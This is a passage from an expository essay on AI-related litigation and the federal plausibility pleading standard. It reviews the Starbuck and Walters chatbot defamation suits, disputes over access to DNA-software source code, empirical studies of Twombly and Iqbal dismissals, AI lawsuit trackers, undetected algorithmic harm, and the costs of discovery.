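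### A chatbot's account of its own programming

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued Google in Delaware in October 2025 over false statements by Bard, the predecessor of its Gemini chatbot. According to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026), he alleged that Bard had accused him of sexual assault, linked him to the white supremacist Richard Spencer and offered arguments for his execution. He also claimed, based on the chatbot's output, that Google had deliberately biased the model against him.

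On July 24, 2026, Judge Meghan Adams refused to dismiss the case. She said it was too early to rule out that the chatbot could "review and understand its own programming". She called the theory sensational but wrote that "in the absence of any discovery, the court will not disregard the theory".

In this case, the chatbot's false accusations are more useful evidence than its statement about Google's intentions. The accusations are themselves the alleged wrong, so records of them directly support the claim. The statement about Google's intentions is evidence only if the chatbot had access to information about them, and experiments on how models explain themselves give little reason to believe that it did. Adams made no finding that the statement was reliable and declined to decide the question without evidence from Google.

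The ruling also depends on where Starbuck sued. Delaware courts let a claim proceed if the claimant could conceivably win, a lower standard than the plausibility federal courts require under *Twombly*. A federal judge might have found the chatbot's statement too speculative. In Mobley's case, a federal court held that a hundred rejections did not make intent plausible, whereas the Delaware court let Starbuck's theory of deliberate bias proceed on the basis of a chatbot's statement.

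Mark Walters, a radio host, sued OpenAI for defamation in a Georgia state court after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that Walters had been accused of embezzlement. The judge refused to dismiss the complaint but ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, before any trial. The journalist had not believed the answer, OpenAI had warned users about errors, and Walters had not shown the necessary fault or any damage. An accurate record of a chatbot's output can therefore prove that a statement was made without proving the rest of a defamation claim.

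### The circular demand for proof

Cen and colleagues use the term "privatization of proof" for a catch-22 over access that they find in many of the disputes they review. A private company controls the evidence and can demand a justification for access that only the evidence would supply. Companies invoke trade secrets and cost, and they also argue that the claimant already has enough information, that the system played only a minor part in the decision, or that disclosure would invade users' privacy. Cen and colleagues propose a three-part test to help judges decide such disputes.

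Cen and colleagues chose their cases from their own knowledge, a casebook, news reports and legal searches. Their review is therefore good evidence that the problem exists and of how companies argue, but not of how common the problem is. In several of the best-known cases, modest outside evidence was enough for the complaint to survive a motion to dismiss, and the circular demand hurt plaintiffs later, in discovery. Complaints that never attracted attention, or claims that nobody filed, may have fared worse.

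Cen and colleagues' most systematic evidence comes from criminal cases involving TrueAllele, a program that estimates how likely it is that a DNA mixture includes a particular person's DNA. They identified 24 proceedings in which defendants sought access to its source code, and courts refused to order disclosure in 21 of them.

| Rule for admitting scientific evidence | Access refused | Access ordered |
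|---|---|---|
| *Frye*: general acceptance by scientists | 12 | 1 |
| Georgia's *Harper* standard | 4 | 0 |
| Virginia's *Spencer* standard | 2 | 1 |
| *Daubert*, which considers testing and error rates: state courts | 3 | 0 |
| *Daubert*: federal courts | 0 | 1 |

Refusals were common under most of these rules, though some rows contain too few cases for a useful comparison. The figures also do not apply directly to civil lawsuits, because these defendants were challenging the prosecution's evidence, whereas a civil claimant must prove that a system was at fault and that the fault caused harm.

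In *People v. Superior Court (Chubbs)* (2015), a California appeals court refused access because the defence had not shown a specific need, reasoning that published descriptions already explained the program's method. But a description of a method cannot show whether programmers implemented it correctly.

In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeals court ordered disclosure of the source code for TrueAllele, a DNA analysis program. Its maker, Cybergenetics, or law enforcement had conducted 35 of the 36 validation studies, and the version used in the case was newer than all the studies the prosecution cited. The defence also cited an audit of the source code of another DNA program, FST, which had found that the program left out certain genetic data, an error that the published method did not reveal. Nobody had shown that TrueAllele had the same error, but the example illustrated why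 examining its code might matter. All three courts that ordered access heard arguments of this kind.

That partly solves the circular problem, because a claimant may be able to use a fault in a comparable system to justify a closer look at this one. But someone must already have obtained the other system's code, which in FST's case took a court order.

A due process claim against a public body can proceed without proof that its software made an error. Houston teachers argued that their school district had violated due process by using scores from secret software to decide who kept a job. Their expert received more access than any teacher but still could not reproduce the scores. In 2017 the court allowed the due process claim to proceed because the teachers had no meaningful way to check their scores. It did not order the software company to reveal its trade secrets, but said the proper remedy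 would be to stop the district from relying on such scores. The district agreed to stop in a settlement. The teachers did not have to prove that any score was wrong, because being unable to check the scores was itself the injury. Someone suing a private employer or insurer usually cannot bring a due process claim.

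## What research on the plausibility standard has found

Courts have issued too few rulings on AI systems to show how often the plausibility standard keeps plaintiffs from reaching discovery. Researchers have studied that question across federal lawsuits of all kinds, mostly by comparing motions to dismiss from before *Twombly* (2007) with those from after *Iqbal* (2009).

Researchers largely agree that, over that period, defendants filed motions to dismiss in a larger share of cases and judges more often granted those motions with leave to amend, which lets the plaintiff file a corrected complaint. They disagree about whether judges also became more likely to end claims for good, how much of the change the two decisions caused, and how many people the decisions deterred from suing. Nobody has measured how many of the dismissed claims were well founded.

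### More motions, but not clearly more final dismissals

In October 2009 the committee that advises on the federal civil rules asked the Federal Judicial Center (FJC), the courts' research agency, to look for changes in motions to dismiss. *Motions to Dismiss for Failure to State a Claim After Iqbal* (Cecil, Cort and colleagues, 2011) compared 2006 with 2010 in 23 district courts, which received about half of all federal civil cases. It used the courts' electronic files and excluded prisoners' cases and cases in which a party had no lawyer.

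They first counted the cases in which a defendant filed a motion within 90 days. The share rose from 4.0% of about 49,000 cases to 6.2% of about 53,000. They then read judges' orders on such motions from the first half of each year.

| Judge's decision | 2006 (700 orders) | 2010 (1,221 orders) |
|---|---|---|
| Denied the motion | 34.1% | 25.0% |
| Granted at least part of it, with leave to amend | 20.9% | 35.3% |
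| Granted at least part of it, without leave to amend | 45.0% | 39.7% |

All of the growth was in dismissals with leave to amend. About half of the overall increase in granted motions came from homeowners' suits against their lenders, which became much more common after the housing market collapsed in 2008. The sample contained 17 orders in such cases in 2006 and 235 in 2010, and judges granted 92% of the later motions, often for reasons unrelated to plausibility, such as an expired time limit. Without these cases, the share of motions granted at least in part would have risen from 66% to 71% instead of 75%.

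After Cecil and colleagues adjusted for the court, the type of case and whether the plaintiff had already amended the complaint, only the mortgage cases showed a significant increase in granted motions. The share of cases that closed within 90 days of a judge granting a motion was 34.2% in 2006 and 37.7% in 2010, which was not a significant increase.

Cecil and colleagues' adjustment for amended complaints may have removed part of the effect they were looking for. In 2010, 48% of orders involved a complaint the plaintiff had already amended, up from 38%, and they say that plaintiffs tend to amend after the standard changes. If *Iqbal* caused some of those amendments, a model that holds them constant will understate the effect of *Iqbal*.

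The number of dismissals can also grow while the grant rate stays stable, because the grant rate covers only cases in which a defendant files a motion. Multiplying the FJC's filing rate by its rate of dismissals without leave to amend gives about 18 such dismissals per 1,000 cases in 2006 and 25 in 2010, even though a smaller share of motions ended in such dismissals in 2010. Leaving out the mortgage cases lowers the 2010 figure only to 24. The calculation is rough because the filing and dismissal rates come from different sets of cases, but it shows why researchers who count motions can reach different conclusions from those who count lawsuits in the same courts.

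### A larger effect in a commercial database

The studies that found larger effects mostly drew their cases from Westlaw, a commercial database of court opinions. *Do Twombly and Iqbal Matter Empirically?* (Hatamyar 2010) used 1,039 cases decided between 2005 and 2009. The share of motions to dismiss that judges granted in full with leave to amend rose from 6% under *Conley* to 19% in the three months after *Iqbal*. Hatamyar found no significant change in dismissals without leave to amend.

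She did find one when she extended the sample to 1,326 cases and a full year after *Iqbal*, publishing under a new surname. *An Updated Quantitative Study of Iqbal's Impact on 12(b)(6) Motions* (Moore 2012) reports that, with other factors held constant, dismissal without leave to amend was 1.75 times as likely, relative to denial of the motion, as under *Conley*. The odds that such a dismissal would end the whole case were 1.71 times as high. An increase in probability from 50% to 63%, for example, multiplies the odds by 1.71 but makes the event only about a quarter more likely.

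Moore argues that the FJC's choice of cases made the effect look small. The FJC left out people without lawyers, as well as dismissals based on officials' immunity from suit, which Moore considers most like *Iqbal*. When she removed people without lawyers from her own sample and looked at roughly the same months, her results nearly matched the FJC's. Both studies found that judges denied 34% of motions in 2006. For early 2010, the FJC found 25% and Moore found 27%.

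Moore takes this match as evidence that Westlaw is fairly representative. Engstrom (2013) is more suspicious of the database in *The Twiqbal Puzzle and Empirical Study of Civil Procedure*, a critique of about 20 studies. Judges choose which orders to publish, and they may be more likely to publish one that uses a new standard to dismiss a case. Engstrom cites Scott Dodson's count of individual claims, in which the dismissal rate after the two decisions rose from 65.8% to 74.5% in published orders but only from 75.0% to 77.8% in unpublished ones. A sample of mainly published orders would therefore exaggerate the change.

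Moore's search method could add a further bias. For the earlier period, she searched for opinions that cited *Conley* and its "no set of facts" phrase. This would have missed judges who relied on a more recent appeals court decision instead. If they were stricter than the judges who quoted *Conley*, the contrast with *Iqbal* would look too large. Moore replies that she chose the phrase to find out whether the change of wording mattered, and that she suspects few judges left *Conley* out.

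### Studies that found little or no change

In a 2013 study, William Hubbard tried to isolate how judges reacted to the new standard by studying cases that plaintiffs filed before *Twombly* and judges decided after it. Those plaintiffs could not have taken the standard into account when they decided to sue. He found no increase in dismissals. Engstrom calls the design ingenious but notes that the data end in May 2008, a year before *Iqbal* settled that the standard applied to every civil case. Many judges may not have been using it before then.

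*The Effects of Twombly and Iqbal* (Hubbard, 2017) examined the two decisions' effects using more than 700,000 administrative records and nearly 2,000 individually coded cases. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, summarised a preliminary version's answer to whether the decisions had an effect as "not really", except perhaps for plaintiffs without lawyers. Michalski and Wood (2017) studied state courts and found no evidence that Nebraska's adoption of its own plausibility standard changed dismissals.

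Hubbard's 2013 study included only plaintiffs who could not have reacted to the new standard, so it measured only how judges responded. A stricter standard may also discourage people from suing at all, an effect that research based on decided motions would miss because those people do not appear in the records.

### How a grant rate can stay flat while claimants lose access

Gelbach (2012), in *Locking the Doors to Discovery?*, made the fullest version of this argument. A stricter standard can change the number of granted motions to dismiss in four ways. Judges may grant motions they would previously have denied. Defendants may file motions where they would once have answered the complaint and gone on to discovery. Plaintiffs may decide a case is no longer worth bringing. Some disputes may settle instead of going to court, or the reverse. Gelbach calls the last three changes "selection effects"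 because they alter which cases a judge sees.

One of his invented examples has 80 disputes, with no change in settlements.

| What the stricter standard changes | Disputes | Old standard: filed / granted | New standard: filed / granted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing: the judge grants the motion either way | 20 | 20 / 20 | 20 / 20 |
| Nothing: the judge denies the motion either way | 12 | 12 / 0 | 12 / 0 |
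| The judge now grants the motion | 8 | 8 / 0 | 8 / 8 |
| The plaintiff no longer sues, and would have lost on a motion before | 5 | 5 / 5 | 0 / 0 |
| The plaintiff no longer sues, but would have survived a motion before | 5 | 5 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| The defendant now files a motion and wins it | 7 | 0 / 0 | 7 / 7 |
| The defendant now files a motion and loses it | 23 | 0 / 0 | 23 / 0 |
| **Total** | **80** | **50 / 25** | **70 / 35** |

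The grant rate is 50% under both standards, with 25 of 50 motions granted under the old one and 35 of 70 under the new one. But under the new standard, 15 plaintiffs lose to a motion that would previously have failed or that nobody would have filed. Another five never sue, although they would have survived a motion under the old standard. A researcher who compared only the grant rates would miss both effects.

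The rate could even fall while judges became stricter. If defendants won only three of their 30 additional motions instead of seven, judges would grant 31 of 70 motions, or 44%. But in the 40 disputes that draw a motion under either standard, they would grant 28 motions, up from 20 before.

### Putting a minimum on the harm

Nobody can observe how the same case would have gone under both standards, so nobody can fill in the table for real lawsuits. Gelbach's way round this is to calculate a minimum. He counts plaintiffs as negatively affected if they lose at least one claim to a motion but would have reached discovery or a settlement under *Conley*. Among cases in which a defendant files a motion under the new standard, their share is at least

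(*G*₁ − *G*₀) / *M*₁

where *G*₀ and *G*₁ are the numbers of motions granted before and after the change, and *M*₁ is the number filed after it. In the example, this gives (35 − 25)/70, or 14%. The true share is 15/70, or 21%. The minimum is too low because five of the 25 motions granted under the old standard were in cases that plaintiffs later stopped bringing, and the formula subtracts those as well.

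If *g*₀ and *g*₁ are the grant rates and *M*₀ is the earlier number of motions, the same formula can be written as

(*g*₁ − *g*₀) + *g*₀ × (*M*₁ − *M*₀)/*M*₁

The first part is the change in the grant rate, which most other studies report. The second part adds an allowance for the growth in motions. In the example, the first part is zero, so the second makes up the whole 14%.

Gelbach applied the formula to figures from the Federal Judicial Center, including an update that tracked what happened to plaintiffs who were allowed to amend their complaints. Engstrom then recalculated the results, counting only orders that removed at least one plaintiff from the case.

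| Type of case | Grant rate, 2006 | Grant rate, 2010 | Gelbach's minimum share harmed | Engstrom's minimum share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil rights | 60.3% | 68.1% | 18.1% | 4.4% |
| Employment discrimination | 60.9% | 61.1% | 15.4% | 10.8% |
| Contract, tort and other | 55.2% | 56.3% | 21.5% | 11.3% |

The grant rates are those Gelbach used, which count a defendant as having won if it defeats even one claim. In employment discrimination cases the rate hardly changed, yet his minimum is 15.4%, which amounts to about a quarter of the cases in which the defendant won.

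The two sets of minimums measure different things. Gelbach's includes plaintiffs who lost one claim and went on to discovery with the rest, so it overstates how many were shut out. But Engstrom's would exclude Javaid Iqbal, who lost his claims against Ashcroft and Mueller but could continue against the prison guards. A lower minimum also means only that less can be proved from the data, not that fewer people were shut out. In employment cases, Engstrom's figure implies that nearly half of the orders removing a plaintiff entirely would not have done so under *Conley*.

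Both calculations count the whole increase in motions as an effect of the two decisions. But the 2008 recession could have produced more disputes, or weaker ones, and defendants would then have filed more motions even without the decisions. Gelbach left out the mortgage cases for this reason, and he lists growth in the number of underlying disputes among the threats to his results. The assumption matters a great deal because, in five of the six estimates, more than half of the effect comes from the growth in motions.

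Some direct evidence suggests that lawyers reacted to the new standard. Moore cites an FJC survey of employment lawyers in which 94.2% of those representing plaintiffs said they now put more facts in their complaints. Some 74.6% had answered motions that defendants might not have filed before *Twombly* and *Iqbal*, but only 7.2% had lost a case under the new standard. This extra work raises the cost of suing even when the plaintiff defeats the motion.

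Evidence that plaintiffs avoided federal court is weaker. Plaintiffs who feared the new standard could sue in state courts that still used notice pleading, which would give defendants more cases to move from those courts to federal court. An FJC analysis of data from 2005 to 2009 found no increase in such moves relative to states that required more factual detail, but it could not detect people who never sued anywhere.

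The percentages in the table also count only cases in which a defendant filed a motion to dismiss. Since only about 6% of all cases had such a motion, Engstrom estimates that the decisions harmed roughly 1% of plaintiffs. This estimate may be too low, because the 6% includes only motions filed in the first 90 days of a case. Two older FJC studies, which followed cases to their end, found motions to dismiss in 13% to 15% of them.

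In *Can We Learn Anything About Pleading Changes from Existing Data?*, Gelbach (2015) answered Engstrom and Cecil, who had questioned whether his figures should control for other changes between 2006 and 2010, and whether he could combine the FJC's separate data on filed and decided motions. About 28% of the 2010 orders, for instance, came from cases filed before *Iqbal*, so those plaintiffs could not have prepared for it. Gelbach estimates that this could inflate his minimums by two or three percentage points. An error of that size would leave all three of his figures above 12%, and he maintains that neither objection changes the overall conclusion.

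### Why the literature as a whole settles so little

Engstrom's larger complaint is that most of the studies did not measure whether people lost access to the courts. Nearly all of them counted orders or claims instead of plaintiffs. One study recorded a dismissal even when the judge had dismissed a single claim and let others proceed. A plaintiff who loses the two weakest of five claims still goes on to discovery, which may be more efficient as a result. Only three of the roughly 20 studies measured how often a motion removed a plaintiff completely without permission to amend the complaint, and only one followed the plaintiffs who had that permission.

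Engstrom compared the estimates and found that less rigorous studies tended to report larger effects. Victor Quintanilla found that the share of motions granted against Black plaintiffs' claims of race discrimination rose by about 35 percentage points. He used Westlaw and included only cases in which the law did not plainly dictate the result. The FJC's first study found little or no change in job discrimination cases. Moore's estimates of how often plaintiffs lost everything were three to five times the FJC's. Engstrom concluded that the decisions had raised the observed grant rate by less than ten percentage points at most, and that changes in what people filed and contested probably mattered more.

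Engstrom concedes that the comparison is not entirely fair to Quintanilla. Quintanilla was studying racial bias in close cases, where a vague standard gives a judge the most freedom. An effect concentrated in those cases could be large and still barely show in an average over thousands of routine motions.

Engstrom's most damaging point is that the dismissal rate would rise whether judges had become better at spotting hopeless cases or were throwing out good ones. Studies of grant rates therefore cannot show which happened, even with a perfect count of lost plaintiffs.

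### Discrimination and civil rights claims

Discrimination claims raised concern early because they often depend on the defendant's intent or on records that only the defendant holds. Several studies found that such claims fared worse after the decisions, but the studies differ on how much worse and on whether chance could explain the change.

Kendall Hannon's early study, which Cecil and colleagues summarise, found that judges granted 41.7% of motions to dismiss in civil rights cases before *Twombly* and 52.9% soon after it, with little change in other types of case. Joseph Seiner found increases in employment and disability discrimination cases, but neither increase was statistically significant. In Hatamyar's 2010 sample, the share of motions granted in civil rights cases rose from 50% under *Conley* to 53% after *Twombly* and 58% after *Iqbal*. Her later study again found more dismissals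 in constitutional civil rights cases.

After adjustments, the FJC found no significant increase for either group, but its sample was small for detecting one. Judges granted at least part of the motion in 70.3% of 172 civil rights orders in 2006 and 78.0% of 232 in 2010. The 95% interval for that unadjusted difference runs from a fall of one percentage point to a rise of 16. For employment discrimination, the rate went from 67.4% of 95 orders to 70.6% of 119, with an interval from a fall of nine points to a rise of 16. These results are compatible with no effect, but also with one as large as Hannon reported. The supporters of *Iqbal* who cited the FJC report as proof that access had not suffered overstated its findings.

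Reinert (2015), in *Measuring the Impact of Plausibility Pleading*, also compared 2006 with 2010 but reached the opposite conclusion. According to Public Citizen's *Study shows Supreme Court's 2009 decision on pleading standards has significant impact*, dismissals of employment discrimination and civil rights cases had risen significantly, and the increase remained significant after he controlled for other factors. Reinert was not a neutral observer, since he had been Iqbal's lawyer, but his finding points in the same direction as most earlier work.

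He also compared individuals with companies. In 2006, judges dismissed their claims at similar rates. By 2010, the dismissal rate was about the same for corporate plaintiffs but much higher for individuals. Individual defendants' motions succeeded more often than in 2006, but only against other individuals. A company usually has its own records of a contract or a sale and can plead the details from them. That may explain part of the gap, though Reinert's comparison doesn't establish the cause.

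### People without lawyers

Many researchers left people who represent themselves out of their studies. The FJC did so partly because the Supreme Court, shortly after *Twombly*, had told judges to keep reading these people's complaints generously. If judges had followed that instruction consistently, the new standard should have made less difference to them than to other plaintiffs.

*Iqbal* appears to have made more difference to people without lawyers. In Hatamyar's 2010 study, judges granted 67% of motions to dismiss against them under *Conley* and 85% after *Iqbal*, counting dismissals both with and without leave to amend. People without lawyers made up 28% of her plaintiffs and half of those in civil rights cases, so a study that leaves them out misses much of the group that critics of *Iqbal* were worried about.

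The larger sample in her 2012 study also showed an increase. Across all plaintiffs, judges granted 46% of motions in full under *Conley* and 61% after *Iqbal*. When plaintiffs had lawyers, judges granted 53% in full after *Iqbal*.

The 85% figure is uncertain because the sample is small. Hatamyar had only 173 cases from after *Iqbal*, and if the usual 28% of those plaintiffs had no lawyer, the figure is based on about 50 cases. But Hubbard, who otherwise found little effect, named plaintiffs without lawyers as a possible exception. This is the closest the two sides come to agreeing that a particular group lost access.

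### The Supreme Court and the lower courts since 2010

While lower courts were dismissing complaints under *Iqbal*, the Supreme Court seldom did so itself. Reinert's 2025 article examines the Court's opinions from the 15 years after *Iqbal*, along with the briefs and oral arguments. He found only two cases in which the justices rejected a complaint because it alleged too few facts. One was *Wood v. Moss* (2014), in which protesters alleged that officials had moved them because of their views. A map attached to their complaint supported the officials' explanation that the protesters had been standing where they could threaten the President's security. The other was the University of California's suit against the Department of Homeland Security, decided in 2020.

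In other cases the justices either decided on different grounds or ruled on the law and left lower courts to decide whether the complaint contained enough facts. They also declined to review several appeals court decisions that had read *Iqbal* narrowly. Reinert concludes that the Court has been "at most half-hearted" about its own standard. Adam Steinman reached a similar view in 2016 from the opinions alone.

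Reinert's count does not include the 2025 ruling on Mexico's suit against Smith & Wesson, arguably a third case. The justices also choose which cases to hear, and a refusal to review a decision doesn't mean they agree with it. His findings give plaintiffs' lawyers good material for opposing a motion to dismiss, but they are not evidence of what trial judges do. By July 2025, courts had cited *Iqbal* more than 360,000 times.

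*Iqbal & The Evolution of Procedural Scholarship* describes a series of further studies since Engstrom's count in 2013. But the main before-and-after comparisons, by the FJC, Moore, Gelbach and Reinert, all end in 2010, so they cannot show how often a federal judge would dismiss a complaint in 2026. They capture only the first year or so after *Iqbal*, when appeals courts were just beginning to correct trial judges who had applied it too strictly. Dismissals may since have become rarer because judges received more guidance or because plaintiffs learned to write complaints that survive.

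### Whether the dismissed claims were weaker

If judges can pick out weak claims from the complaint alone, the claims that survive should be stronger on average than they were under *Conley*, and defendants should win summary judgment less often. Gelbach tested this prediction with job discrimination and contract cases. In preliminary results from 2012, which Engstrom describes, defendants won summary judgment at the same rate as before.

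Engstrom gives two reasons for caution. First, judges may weigh the likely cost of discovery as well as the chance of success, so they may dismiss a case with moderate prospects because it would be expensive, not because they want to keep only the strongest cases. Second, surviving a motion to dismiss may change the terms on which the parties will settle. If defendants settle the strongest surviving cases, those that reach summary judgment will look no better than before, even if judges have screened out many weak claims.

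Reinert's comparison of 2006 and 2010 was less favourable to the new standard. Cases that survived a motion to dismiss were less likely to succeed in 2010 than in 2006, whereas good screening should have made them more likely to succeed. The recession could have contributed by changing which disputes people took to court, and settlements can also distort this measure. Neither study found an improvement in case quality that would justify the additional dismissals.

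Studying dismissed claims would be more direct, but dismissal normally ends a case before anyone can learn whether the claim had merit. Reinert's *The Costs of Heightened Pleading* (2011) therefore examined cases from the 1990s that trial judges had dismissed for failing to state a claim, but that appeals courts had revived under the more lenient rules of the time. Reinert reasoned that such complaints would have stayed dismissed after *Iqbal*. Once revived, they succeeded about as often as civil cases in general.

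That result suggests that a complaint with few facts is not a reliable sign of a weak claim. But this inference depends on how typical the revived cases were, as Cecil and colleagues point out. These plaintiffs thought their claims were worth the cost of an appeal and persuaded an appeals court to reinstate them, so their claims may have been stronger than most that trial judges dismiss.

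## Whether the threshold turns away well-founded AI claims

The cases Reinert studied suggest that judges sometimes dismiss claims that would have succeeded. A dismissal rate cannot show how often this happens. Suppose claimants file 1,000 complaints about AI systems, and the providers' files would prove 300 of them. The table compares two courts with a lottery that dismisses the same number of complaints.

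| | Court A | Court B | Lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-founded complaints dismissed, of 300 | 60 | 150 | 123 |
| Unfounded complaints dismissed, of 700 | 350 | 260 | 287 |
| Dismissal rate | 41% | 41% | 41% |

Court B wrongly dismisses 2.5 times as many claims as Court A, and does worse than the lottery. A researcher with only the court records could not tell the two courts apart. To do so, the researcher would also need to know what the providers' files contain in the cases that ended before anyone opened those files.

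### What the counts of AI lawsuits cover

None of the main collections of AI lawsuits records whether a claim was well founded. They include George Washington University's *DAIL*, the tracker that the Knight-Georgetown Institute describes in *Tracking Tech-Related Litigation*, a commercial monitor from the consultancy J.S. Held, and ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Map of Copyright Ltgn v. AI cs in United States* (2026). Another is the research dataset in *Visible to the Court* (Yu, Hutson and colleagues, 2026), which comes from a search of a government archive for federal court opinions that mention AI.

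| Collection | What it covers | How cases get in |
|---|---|---|
| George Washington University | AI cases from the complaint onward, with or without a published decision; includes disputes over whether an AI can be an inventor, but not lawsuits over patents that may involve AI | A professor and students add cases they learn of |
| Knight-Georgetown Institute | Mainly federal cases about technology companies, with some state and foreign ones | Regular updates, with suggestions from users |
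| J.S. Held | AI disputes worldwide, 93% of them in the United States | Public third-party sources |
| ChatGPT Is Eating the World | 139 copyright suits against AI companies by August 31, 2026 | Only United States copyright suits qualify |
| Yu and colleagues | 559 federal opinions from 2006 to April 2026 | A search term has to appear in the first ten pages |

A collection that depends on people hearing about cases tends to miss obscure ones. If someone without a lawyer sues over a rejected application and loses within months, the case might get no press coverage. The copyright map marks some suits as settled or voluntarily dismissed, but a claimant can settle a weak case or drop a strong one, so neither label is evidence of merit.

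Yu and colleagues' collection is the most systematic, though it contains opinions rather than lawsuits, and one lawsuit can produce several. Of the 559 opinions, 217 were about the use of AI in the litigation itself, such as a court filing written with a chatbot. The other 342 included 135 about intellectual property and only 22 about discrimination or bias.

Yu and colleagues compare court opinions with the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI harms. Discrimination or unequal performance across groups is the subject of 14.88% of the database's entries and, by their count, 4.69% of court opinions. Their total includes opinions about AI in court filings. Without those, the share is 6.4%, still less than half the share among incidents.

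The gap is weak evidence that courts turn away good discrimination claims. Yu and colleagues searched for "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning", and they acknowledge that this misses opinions that refer to an "algorithm" or an "automated decision system", terms that might well appear in disputes about tenant screening or insurance. The incident database is also selective, since it includes only incidents that somebody noticed and reported.

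Even a complete count of dismissals would combine cases dismissed for different reasons. Yu and colleagues describe cases that ended because the claimant lacked standing or had agreed to arbitration, or because Section 230 blocked the claim. In *Force v. Facebook*, for example, an appeals court held that Section 230 barred claims over recommendations of content linked to terrorist attacks, so it never considered whether the algorithm had caused harm. The law firm Alston & Bird (2025) found that many rulings on motions to dismiss in AI-related cases depended on issues unrelated to AI, such as whether a company had knowingly misled its investors. A stricter or looser plausibility standard would not have changed the outcome of many of these cases.

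### Which claims are most exposed

The risk that the plausibility standard will block a well-founded AI claim depends largely on whether the fault shows in the system's outputs and whether the claimant can afford to test for it.

| | Claimant can afford a test | Claimant cannot afford a test |
|---|---|---|
| **Fault shows in outputs** | Low risk: a newspaper whose articles a chatbot reproduces | High risk, unless someone else runs the test: an applicant rejected by a biased screening product |
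| **Fault does not show in outputs** | High risk: a publisher whose articles a company copied to train a model that never repeats them | Highest risk: a user whose app secretly keeps data it promised to delete |

A parent with a record of a chatbot giving a child instructions for self-harm needs no test at all.

The queries may be the cheapest part of a test for the rejected applicant. Detecting a disadvantage as small as the one An and colleagues found for Black men would take roughly 36,000 résumés, which would cost $360 at an assumed price of one cent each. But the applicant would also need access to the employer's version of the product and an expert who could defend the results.

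A class action can spread these costs. Of the 150 opinions with individual plaintiffs, Yu and colleagues counted 37 in class actions, 25 of which involved consumer protection law. They note that discrimination by an algorithm is harder to litigate as a class action because the harm can differ from person to person. An applicant can also cite a test that a university or newspaper has already published, if it covers the product at issue.

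Money helps much less when the fault doesn't show in the system's output. A publisher can pay for millions of queries and still find no copied text. Before discovery, it has to rely on the AI company's technical papers, a leak, or evidence about a similar system.

Sometimes the evidence a court might expect does not exist. *K.W. v. Armstrong* concerned a tool that Idaho's health department used to set budgets for disabled people's care. The court ordered the department to hand over the tool's method, its training data and the weight it gave each factor. The plaintiffs also asked for records of accuracy and bias tests, and learned that the department had never run any, so no plaintiff could have met a requirement to include an official error rate in the complaint.

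The plausibility standard probably turns away some well-founded AI claims, most often those of individuals whose records could be explained by a fault in the system or by something innocent. No study has counted such dismissals, so this is an inference from how the standard works.

### Claims that nobody files

Many people harmed by an AI system never reach a motion to dismiss, because they don't know that software rejected them or treated others better. Kim and Eisler add that even applicants who suspect an algorithm cannot tell which of several programs was responsible. They conclude that much algorithmic discrimination goes undetected, and that this matters more than legal obstacles such as standing or trade secrecy.

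Kim (2026) makes a broader version of the argument in *Incognito Consumer Harm*, about wrongdoing that companies design so that most victims will not notice it. Examples include a robot vacuum that secretly records video in people's homes and a dating app that keeps photo IDs it promised to delete. Victims who notice nothing do not complain, hire lawyers or alert regulators, so the wrongdoing comes to light mainly through leaks, hacks and whistleblowers. Kim adds that many proposed remedies, such as higher damages, assume somebody has already detected the harm.

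Courts and scholars base their picture of AI harm on injuries visible enough to litigate. This creates a kind of survivorship bias, because those injuries may be unlike the rest. For example, a chatbot's false accusation is much easier to notice than a slightly lower score on a job application.

Kim's argument fits AI faults imperfectly. A company that secretly records people is hiding what it does, but bias in a screening system can go unnoticed without anyone hiding it, and even the provider may not know about it. Penalties for concealment would do nothing about such bias. The argument also gives no way to estimate how much harm goes undetected, since a lack of complaints about a product is consistent with both widespread undetected harm and no harm.

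A made-up example shows why awareness can matter as much as the threshold. Suppose a faulty system wrongly rejects 1,000 people, 50 of them learn that software rejected them, ten of those sue, and judges dismiss five of the ten claims at the threshold. Abolishing the threshold would let all ten claims reach discovery instead of five. Raising awareness from 5% to 10% would also bring ten claims to discovery if the other proportions stayed the same, because 100 people would learn about the software, 20 would sue, and judges would dismiss half of the claims.

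The two obstacles also interact, because a person who does suspect a fault may not find a lawyer willing to take a claim that a judge will probably dismiss.

### The case for a firm threshold

A lenient rule also does harm, because discovery can burden providers whose systems are sound and people who have nothing to do with the lawsuit. In the New York Times case, OpenAI objected that the news publishers wanted it to respond to nearly 500 million requests for admission, which are statements a party must admit or deny. For several months in 2025, a court order also required OpenAI to keep records of ChatGPT conversations even if users had deleted them. A court may reasonably impose such burdens for a strong claim, but they serve no purpose if the claim is unfounded.

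The cost of discovery also distorts settlements. A provider that expects to pay *D* to defend a case, and has a probability *p* of losing damages of *L*, saves money by settling for anything less than

*pL* + *D*

Suppose *L* is $200,000 and *D* is $300,000. The provider would pay up to $310,000 to settle a weak claim with a 5% chance of success, and up to $420,000 to settle a strong claim with a 60% chance. The strong claim is 12 times as likely to succeed, but the most the provider would pay to settle it is only about a third higher. The effect is smaller in practice, because claimants have costs too and a company that expects many similar suits may refuse to settle the first. Still, the example shows why a firm threshold can protect a provider that would win at trial.

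Discovery can also expose trade secrets. A court can restrict who sees confidential material, but the opposing lawyers and experts still learn what is in it. The party seeking discovery may be a competitor. In 57 of the 135 intellectual property opinions that Yu and colleagues studied, one owner of an AI system was suing another, which was the most common pairing. If a complaint with few supporting facts were enough to get access to a company's files, its rivals might use the rule more than injured individuals would.

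Complaints have also become much easier to write. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, studied federal civil cases of all kinds except those brought by prisoners. The share involving people without lawyers was about 11% for two decades, then rose to 16.8% in fiscal year 2025. The increase came mostly in areas such as civil rights and consumer credit, not in complex areas such as patents. Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, found a similar rise, from 11.33% to 16.94%.

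Shah and Levy also ran an AI-text detector on 1,600 complaints. It flagged 1% of those from 2023 and 18% of those from early 2026. By mid-2025, cases involving people without lawyers generated 158% more docket entries in their first 180 days than before the AI tools appeared. Each entry, such as a motion or an order, can take up court time. They cannot prove that AI caused the increase, because everyone got the tools at once.

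They found that the quality of these cases, judged by outcome, changed little. If the quality is about the same, the number of well-founded complaints has probably grown along with the number of weak ones. A stricter standard would then dismiss some well-founded complaints, though supporters of a firm threshold can point out that judges now have many more weak ones to sort through.

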